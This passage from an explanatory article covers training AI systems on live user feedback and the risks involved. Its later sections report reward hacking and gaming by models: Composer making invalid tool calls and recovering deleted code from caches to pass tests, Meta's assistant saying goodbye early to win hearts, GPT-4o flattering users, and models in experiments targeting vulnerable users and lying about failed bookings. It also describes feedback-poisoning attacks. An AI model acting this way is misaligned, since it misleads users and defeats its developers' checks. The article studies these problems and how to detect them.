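Here J is the average reward, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Each answer y shifts the weights to make that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward r. The formula is correct only if the average covers answers from the model being trained, which are called on-policy data. After a single update, the answers in the log come from an older model, so the developer needs new ones.

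Suppose an assistant's reminder letters are too long and users prefer the shorter ones, so training shortens them. Fresh reactions would show when the letters had become short enough, but training on the old log would still favour shorter ones. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for the five-hour cycle, since older data makes it more likely that training will push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The developer could reweight the old answers, but the weights become extreme for long answers, and a coding agent's answers are very long.

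To test the value of fresh data in a live product, Meta trained two copies of a chatbot, one on conversations with its latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. People who used the first copy engaged with it 10.6% more.

Fresh data is still noisy, because a programmer may complain about good code or silently fix bad code. If half of all answers get a good reaction, the share measured from 100 answers will typically be off by five percentage points, and from a million answers by 0.05. Cursor therefore needs very large batches to detect the small effect of each change. A product with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic might need up to three weeks to collect as much data as Cursor does in five hours.

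Fast cycles also make slow outcomes harder to use. If a shop owner reported the result of invoice advice six weeks later, a developer on a five-hour cycle could have released about 200 newer versions in the meantime. The report would still be useful for training a reward model or checking whether an early sign of success was reliable, but it would no longer be on-policy data.

### What Cursor's test measured

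Cursor checked the method with an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions in live use. The results for Composer 1.5 were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| Programmer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first measure is the closest to an outcome, because programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work. But code that stays in place can still have hidden bugs. Jackson and colleagues do not define how long an edit had to last or give margins of error. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so its training can reflect only what happens to the edit soon after that. The share of surviving edits can also rise if the model avoids difficult ones, which Composer learned to do at one point.

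Dissatisfied follow-ups mostly measure user approval. Latency measures neither approval nor outcomes, but it may have affected the other results, since people who get an answer sooner could be less inclined to complain.

The test is good evidence that training on live use can improve a product by a few percent. It used an older model, and Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, both built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Jackson and colleagues expect later agents to work for hours before a person looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer, but it would cover finished work, which is closer to a real-world outcome.

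### Meta's chatbot for conversation

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower loop at Meta, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind the characters, starting from its open model Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed at intervals of about three to six weeks.

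For each version of the chatbot, Meta filters logged conversations for privacy and safety and selects a varied sample. Annotators compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they will find more engaging. Other models predict users' reactions, such as whether someone will continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta trains the chatbot first on the best of several candidate replies, then by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

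Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too easy to exploit as a direct reward. People often click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the reply is a compliment or a goodbye, so a model trained on those clicks could learn to flatter. The team used the predicted reactions only to help choose training examples.

Meta then tested each new version against the current one for seven days. "Breadth" measures how regularly people used the chatbot, and "depth" measures how much they used it if they used it at all. The changes, with approximate 95% margins of error, were:

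| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but these figures show six, of which only four were clearly above zero on both. Some of the gains also came from new features. Version 9 introduced images on request, which Nie and colleagues credit with a 1.7% rise in breadth, equal to the version's entire gain. The gain in version 10 came mainly from images that the chatbot added without being asked.

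Version 12 did badly because training had overfitted the reward model, raising the scores without making the replies more engaging. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team decided to keep later versions below 65%. Yet version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth, so the disagreement between the two reward models was probably a better warning of overfitting than the high score.

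Meta's results show that repeated training can make people use a chatbot more. When people use a chatbot for entertainment, their return is some evidence that they got what they wanted. It doesn't show whether they were better off, and a seven-day test cannot detect effects that take months to appear.

### A medication assistant that learned from pharmacists

*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at Alibaba that asks people about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. Its training method, Learn-to-Ask, uses hindsight from records of pharmacists' conversations with patients.

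At each point in a conversation, a language model reads the rest of the record and lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to discover. If there are none left, the right decision is to stop asking. The assistant's reward, leaving out a small adjustment for format and length, is

R = Rₛ × (1 + β × Rₐ)

Rₛ is 1 if the assistant correctly decides whether to continue, and 0 otherwise. Rₐ is 1 for a question aimed at one of the missing facts, 0.5 for a relevant but less precise question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. β sets how much the question counts. Because the two parts are multiplied, even an excellent question earns no reward if the assistant should have stopped.

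In tests on 400 recorded conversations, training raised a small model's share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41%. After training, it stopped at the right time in 93% of cases, up from 16%. For the live service, Alibaba used a larger model and more than 100 times as much data.

A four-week A/B test compared that model with the previous one. The new model obtained complete information 93% of the time, and 88% of its questions were good. Wei and colleagues do not give the previous model's scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also report that conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in a human-run service. That comparison used the service's historical data, not the control group in the A/B test, so differences between the customers could explain some of the higher purchase rate.

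Wei and colleagues conclude that their internal measures predict task success. The evidence is weak because one model with high scores and high sales can't show that the two rise together. A better test would compare several models to see whether those that asked better questions also had more success. A purchase is also a poor measure of success for patients, who may buy a medicine that doesn't help or that they didn't need. The logs record what pharmacists asked next but not whether patients recovered.

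### How often to update

How often a model can usefully be updated depends partly on how much feedback it receives. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for NVIDIA's more than 30,000 employees that collected 495 examples of negative feedback in three months. That is roughly one every five hours, so a cycle like Composer's would train on a single complaint at a time. The team instead analysed the failures, found two common types and trained models to fix them. One of these models, which chooses the source for each question, was 96% accurate and a tenth the size of the model it replaced.

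A model's training can become outdated within a month. One of Meta's reward models agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on data from September 2024, but only 57.2% of the time on data from October, when guessing would have scored 50%. Adding the October data to its training raised the October score to 72.1%.

Other systems go out of date more slowly. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at TikTok that rewrites people's video searches using the last video they watched. It learns from which results people click or skip. The team has retrained it weekly for more than five months, and considers daily updates unnecessary because what people mean by their searches changes slowly.

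### Changing the weights, or only prompts and notes

A developer can often change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing its instructions or giving it notes from earlier work. This takes effect immediately and is easy to undo. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using a model with nine billion parameters on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task.

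| How the model learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Weight updates by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Records of past attempts in its context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Records of past attempts helped most because the model no longer had to rediscover how each setting worked. But in the database tasks, they also led the model to increasingly submit answers without running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. The type of weight update also mattered. SDPO, the self-distillation method that improved models trained on user complaints, gave 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than no learning.

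No setting in the experiment had more than 44 tasks, which favours records. In the database setting, which had the most tasks, weight updates alone did about as well as records. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) found that updating an assistant's weights while its user was away worked better than giving it a memory, but tested this on only one invented user over four days.

Context is also limited in size, as *CLaaS* (2026) argues in proposing a system that updates agents' weights during use. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, doubts that notes can ever be enough for some skills. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each leaving notes for the next. However good the notes became, the next student still could not play on the first attempt.

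For invoice advice, it makes sense to keep facts about one shop in notes and use the weights for skills that help many shops. The notes can then record that a particular customer always pays late without changing the advice other shops get.

### One shared model or a copy for each user

Cursor pools what it learns from all its users in one model, though it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Pooling helps because one user provides very little data. A shop that sends 20 invoices a month would need more than three years to tell whether a discount raised its on-time payments from 50% to 60%, since this takes about 760 outcomes. Thousands of shops together could supply that many outcomes in a month. But a pooled model may learn an average that suits few people, such as a polite tone that works for most customers but fails with one shop's worst payers.

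Separate copies are also expensive to run. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and it can use one reading for thousands of conversations that share the same weights. Patel estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only with more than 2,400 conversations at once. A person with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing for the same answers. A large company could generate enough traffic to run its own copy efficiently, so Patel expects personalised weights to favour big organisations.

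This cost applies mainly to full copies. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can train while leaving the main model unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, an adapter of the size Mirtaheri and colleagues used has about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many as the grid. Many users can share the main model, each with a separate adapter. But an adapter may be too small to learn everything a company wants its model to learn, and Patel's estimate assumes that full updates are necessary.

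Pooling also spreads mistakes and attacks. Patel asks how a developer could stop users from deliberately teaching a shared model to misbehave. If each user had a separate copy, a malicious user would mostly damage their own copy.

### Keeping old skills

New training can overwrite weights that older abilities depend on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Meta's chatbot lost some of Llama's technical skill as it learned to be engaging:

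| Test | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (difficult mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

The losses happened even though Meta used two common methods to reduce forgetting. It mixed some of Llama's original training examples with the new ones and penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier version. Both probably helped, since general knowledge recovered completely and mathematics partly, but programming continued to get worse. A chatbot for conversation may not need to program, but a general assistant does, so its developer has to test old skills even when the new training is unrelated to them.

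Forgetting is easier to avoid if the developer can keep all the old data. Meta trained its reward models on each new batch together with the earlier ones, and their accuracy on the old batches stayed about the same. With conversations, retention limits and deleted accounts can make it impossible to keep all the old data.

### When to hold back or undo an update

A bad update is easiest to reject before release. At TikTok, each week's candidate model has to beat the current one on three measures related to the reward when tested on searches from the following week. It must also stay within limits on four measures of stability, including the length of its rewrites and how often they reach the maximum length. If it fails any of these tests, the old model stays in use and the team tries again with the next week's data.

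Over five months, this rule accepted 16 of 20 candidates. Of the four it rejected, one had a lower reward and three failed only on stability. Wen and colleagues note that a test based on the reward alone would have accepted those three. The stability measures had also exposed a case of reward hacking during an earlier trial.

Some faults appear only in live use, so a developer should release an update to a small group first and keep the previous version ready. The developer also has to decide in advance what will trigger a return to that version, such as a set rise in complaints. Otherwise the developer will be tempted to wait for more data while users get worse answers. TikTok limits the damage in another way, by adding the rewritten search to its existing ranking system alongside the original search, so people still get the original results if the model fails.

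Restoring the old weights doesn't undo what people have already done. If a model writes offensive payment reminders, the developer can withdraw it within minutes, but the customers will already have read them.

### Testing a model that changes every day

Developers have usually done their most thorough safety tests between the end of training and release. They may have a red team try to make the model do something dangerous, and they may measure whether it could help with a cyberattack. These tests take days or weeks, and the results apply to a fixed set of weights. In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a fixed model and do not suit one that keeps changing.

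Patel argues that if a model changes daily, regulators should not give special importance to the moment before release. He suggests monthly or quarterly risk inspections of the developer instead, and thinks it would be a mistake to write today's testing methods into law. Such inspections can find problems that the model acquired after its first release.

But at Composer's pace, a monthly inspection would cover only about one version in 146. The others would reach users without an outside check, and some harms, such as helping someone with a cyberattack, cannot be reversed a month later. Companies that update frequently can also still test before release. Cursor and TikTok both run automatic tests on each candidate, and Meta had a red team review every version of its chatbot.

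Large jumps in ability still happen at identifiable moments. Cursor and SpaceX have been training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute. The release of such a model is an obvious time to run a full set of tests, however often the developer updates it later.

Automatic tests can also miss a gradual decline when updates are frequent. Suppose each update makes a model 0.1 percentage points worse at refusing dangerous requests, which is too little for one test to detect. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at Composer's pace, the model would be 10 points worse, even though each version had looked as safe as the one before. The developer therefore has to compare new versions with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version.

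A developer that learns from use also has a commercial reason to shorten the tests, because it loses some learning for every month it delays a release. Patel gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company used internally from February 2026 and released in June. A competitor that released earlier could have spent those four months learning from its users.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to regulate medical software that changes after approval. Since a change in the law in late 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan has three main parts:

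1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop, test and release them, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how it will control the risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan may need a separate review. The FDA's guidance covers updates that are the same for everyone and updates that adapt a device to one hospital or patient, so the approach could apply to both pooled and personal models.

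A similar plan for a chatbot could allow daily training on users' reactions as long as each version passed agreed tests. A new base model, access to new tools or a marked increase in a dangerous ability would require a full review. Inspectors could check a random sample of stored versions to see whether the developer was following the plan.

Medical software usually has a narrow purpose, such as detecting signs of a stroke on a brain scan, and the manufacturer can measure how well it does this. The main difficulty is that retraining a general assistant to write better payment reminders could also change how it answers questions about medicines. A plan for updating an assistant would therefore have to set limits on its behaviour in many areas, including those the developer did not intend to change.

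## When the model learns to please or mislead instead of help

An update can raise a model's reward, pass every test and still leave users worse off. The reward usually measures something that tends to accompany a good outcome, such as a thumbs-up, and training may increase that signal without improving the outcome. Researchers call this reward hacking. Known cases range from a coding agent that asked too many questions to a simulated therapist that encouraged drug use, and none required the model to intend harm.

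### Why training exploits a stand-in for the outcome

Suppose a developer can't see whether customers pay their invoices, so it trains on shop owners' thumbs-up clicks instead. The reward for an answer then has two parts:

R = V + E

V is how much the answer helps the owner, and E is everything else that affects the click, such as a confident tone. Training raises the average of R without distinguishing V from E. If it is hard to give better advice but easy to sound more confident, most of the increase will come from E.

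Suppose two answers recommend the same discount. One adds that discounts work for about six shops in ten, and 70% of owners like that answer. The other promises that customers will start paying on time, and 80% like it. The discount works equally well either way, but training makes the model more likely to give the promise. An owner who believes it may spend money that hasn't arrived, so V can fall while R rises.

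A signal such as user approval can predict outcomes well in old logs and still fail once a developer trains on it. People may like answers that make rash promises, but as long as the model rarely gives such answers, most of the ones people like are good. Training then produces more of every kind of answer that people like, including kinds that were too rare to affect the original correlation.

### Composer's broken calls and needless questions

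The mildest cases come from Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which acts by sending instructions called tool calls to the surrounding software. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training, so Composer could avoid the bad reward for a failed task by making an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail.

The model could learn to make broken calls without being directly rewarded for them. When most attempts at a hard task earn a bad reward, training makes those attempts less likely, so any output that doesn't earn one becomes more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

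Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, but asking a question instead could not. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

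Cursor's reward for Tab similarly gives 0 for showing no suggestion. A programmer loses little when Tab shows nothing, because they didn't ask for a suggestion. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug is left without the fix if Composer doesn't attempt it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real programmers notice that their work isn't done, and each hack serves as a bug report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two examples of cheating from training in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from codebases. In one, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache, and in the other, it reconstructed the code it needed from compiled files. Both tricks could pass the tests that determined the reward. Cursor found them with AI monitoring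 tools, so live users are not the only way to expose cheating.

Having live users also didn't prevent either of Composer's earlier faults, because the reward didn't properly reflect programmers' annoyance. Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and reward hacking is a problem precisely when the reward fails to do that.

The argument fails when users cannot tell that something is wrong. A programmer may keep code with a hidden security flaw. In the shopping experiment that tested training with hindsight, people rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the better one until they learned what they had bought. Users are also unlikely to report a fault they enjoy.

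### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta trained its AI assistant to win heart reactions, which people leave by pressing on a message (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). About one message in 1,000 gets a heart.

Hearts looked like a good choice for two reasons. When hearts made up a 10 percentage point larger share of a new user's first day, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. A reward model trained on hearts also predicted how often people would give them to ten versions of the assistant, with a correlation of 0.95, though Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to win hearts.

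When it did, it tested two new versions against the existing one, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts in training | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to get one. So the model learned to say goodbye too early. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the old one.

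The increase in hearts was small in absolute terms. For every 100,000 replies, the most heavily trained version received about 28 extra hearts and produced about 2,080 extra replies containing "bye". The reward model correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts, but hearts had become a worse measure of whether the assistant was helping.

Rewarding hearts can also conflict with safety, because people seldom give one to an assistant that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward. To limit the goodbyes, Han and colleagues recommend a lower weight on hearts and suggest rewarding them only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. Even at the lower weight, replies with "bye" nearly tripled. The team behind Meta's AI characters avoided the problem by not using such reactions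 as a direct reward.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In a more serious case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update reached hundreds of millions of people. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

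A modest change in how the reward signals are weighted can reverse a behaviour. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 2 points on the primary signal and raises it by 3 points on clicks. If clicks count for 30% of the reward and the primary signal for the rest, flattery lowers the total by 0.5 points, so training discourages it. If clicks count for 45%, flattery raises the total by 0.25 points, so training encourages it.

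OpenAI's automatic tests mostly gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

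OpenAI monitored use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's general instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also considered an early trial for volunteers and said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

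Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than it may sound. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the flattering version, so rewarding return visits would have favoured the same model.

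The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. The company kept it because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how much harm the thumbs reward caused, because the April update was in full use for only about three days and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway.

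In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model that outside experts judged safer. Some users found it colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So a developer that fixes a reward can still face commercial pressure to bring the old behaviour back.

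After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. A model that treated only those people badly would still look good on average. An earlier experiment had shown how training on feedback could produce such a model.

### Models that single out vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well. In each round it talked to these users, and another model rated its answers from their point of view. Training then treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

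| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user trying something harmful and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

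The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Every simulated user in those runs rewarded the bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, since many people value honest advice. So the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their urges, it learned to encourage those users' urges while still giving the others appropriate advice.

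The reason is visible in the average that training tries to raise:

average reward = 0.02 × reward from vulnerable users + 0.98 × reward from everyone else

A model that encouraged every user's urges would lose far more from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. But a model that can tell the groups apart can gain from the 2% without losing from the 98%, so sensible feedback from most users does not protect the rest.

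In the main experiment, the model saw notes about each user, and the notes on vulnerable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model didn't need such an obvious clue. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, it learned to select users by favourite colour when that was the only difference in the notes. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to judge from the conversation itself, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

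Williams and colleagues tried mixing in examples from ordinary safety training, but this did little, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in all four settings. In booking assistance, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

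Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the damage. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. The extra safety examples improved some scores while the therapy model remained harmful, so a developer could easily conclude that they had worked. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

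The experiment shows what training on feedback can produce, but not how often this happens in practice. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers call it unrealistic that harmful choices in the action-advice setting led to better feedback. No real people took part, but Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which training on ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

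### Whether newer models do the same

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Later, in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between two messages, and the model learned from the winner. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

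With that version, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, and the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The models had been instructed to stay truthful. Across both training methods, some kind of harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate and also won more readers, so accuracy and popularity don't always conflict.

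El and Zou also tested the product descriptions on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's to the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that training with simulated customers can make a model more persuasive to real ones, but the test didn't measure whether buyers would have been satisfied with their purchases.

Larger models can be more or less harmful than smaller ones, depending on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings from Williams and colleagues' experiment. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy talk (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

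Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the action-advice setting one feature at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between model size and harm. Larger models seem better at following explicit cues to be careful, but they are also better at noticing subtle signs, such as a user who writes as if seeking approval, and using them to earn a higher rating.

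Safety training provided much of the protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it were about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots. The method of learning from feedback probably mattered too. Williams and colleagues selected the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful answer could strongly influence training. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, so training mainly reinforced what the model was already likely to write.

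The finding therefore holds for some models released in 2025, but it depends on the setting and the training method. All the models in these three papers are far smaller than today's leading ones. The ChatGPT episode shows that a leading model of its time could learn from users' feedback to flatter them, but it doesn't show that the model learned to target vulnerable people.

Simulated users may also exaggerate the danger. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic than the people they talked to in real conversations, but less sycophantic than simulated users. If simulated users are too agreeable, flattery may win their approval more easily than it would win real people's. Newer remedies to test include rewards aimed specifically at deception and models that monitor themselves. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites work on both.

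### Users who send false feedback

People can also mislead a model on purpose. For example, a company that lends money against unpaid invoices could open hundreds of accounts to report that its service worked, hoping an assistant would then recommend it to every shop owner.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could achieve just by writing prompts and rating the answers, as ordinary users can. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them malicious. In multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the form of the attack. The model's score on a general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

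Diluting the malicious ratings with honest ones was largely ineffective. After training on 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects do little to push it back.

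The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It generally did not repeat the false claims until the researchers made half of 10,000 ratings malicious, and even then it repeated them in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach, presumably because the model could already write it. With 200 malicious ratings out of 2,000, the model included a known security weakness in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues report similar effects with another common training method, but they did not test the safeguards of commercial systems.

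An attacker could most easily influence advice on subjects that get few honest reports. If 12 shop owners a week report on invoice advice, 100 false reports would outnumber eight weeks of honest ones. The developer can limit how much each account counts and give more weight to payment records, which are harder to fake than messages. It can also survey a random sample of established users, since an attacker can't choose to be in it.

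### Checks that can reveal the problem

Developers can ask people to rate an answer immediately and again once they know the result. A new version is suspect if its early ratings improve more than its later ones. In the shopping experiment, only the second rating exposed the misleading chatbot. Later ratings still miss some harm, because people who still believe something false may still approve of the answer that misled them. Developers should therefore use measured outcomes, such as payments, wherever they can.

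Developers also need to break results down by type of user. Suppose harmful answers rise from 1% to 90% among 2% of users and stay at 1% among everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 2.8%, and a random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten from the affected group. The developer can examine extra conversations with people who seem distressed, dependent or easily persuaded, but harmful answers can depend on a trait that nobody thought to check, such as a favourite colour. The developer can also ask the model the same question with different descriptions of the user and look for answers that change when they shouldn't.

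The developer can catch some faults by tracking how often each version of the model asks questions, makes edits, refuses requests, praises the user or says goodbye. These counts have no single correct value, but the developer should explain any sharp change before release, even if the reward has improved. People should also test each version by hand, and their doubts should be enough to delay a release. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the April update that the company's measurements had missed.

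The developer should also keep some outcomes out of training and use them only as a test. For example, if it rewards advice that gets invoices paid on time, it could use repeat orders as the test. If payments improve but repeat orders fall, the model has probably learned to recommend putting too much pressure on customers. The test outcome must be one that the same trick can't improve. Return visits would have been a poor test for ChatGPT, since flattery raised them along with the ratings.

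Reserved outcomes become less reliable if the developer repeatedly uses them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, but their measured results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The version with the highest result will typically look about 1.9 points better than average. To find out whether that version is better, the developer needs outcomes from users whose results were not used to choose it.

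## When the system changes the people it learns from

Suppose an assistant tells shop owners that builders usually pay late. The owners ask builders for money up front and send them sterner reminders, so the builders pay friendlier suppliers first. In the next batch of payment records, builders pay even later. The assistant's advice helped cause the lateness it is now learning to predict, even though the records are accurate and the model has not exploited a flaw in its reward.

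In the builders' case, unlike in reward hacking, the signal still tracks the outcome, but the outcome itself has changed. This can be harder to notice than reward hacking, because a developer who checks the model against new data will find that it predicts well.

### Predictions that influence their own outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) also describes predictions that make themselves wrong, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. Sometimes the influence is intended, as in US school districts that predict which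 pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. The prediction then turns out wrong whenever the help works.

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution, D, which gives the probability of each case the model might meet. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with weights θ. They then define the performative risk:

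PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Changing the weights changes both the predictions and the people, so θ appears twice. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. Retraining it on those data returns the same model.
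- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each alternative judged on the data that the alternative itself would produce.

### When repeated retraining settles

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. People then watch those videos for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average for one video is

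minutes watched = 10 + 0.5 × predicted minutes

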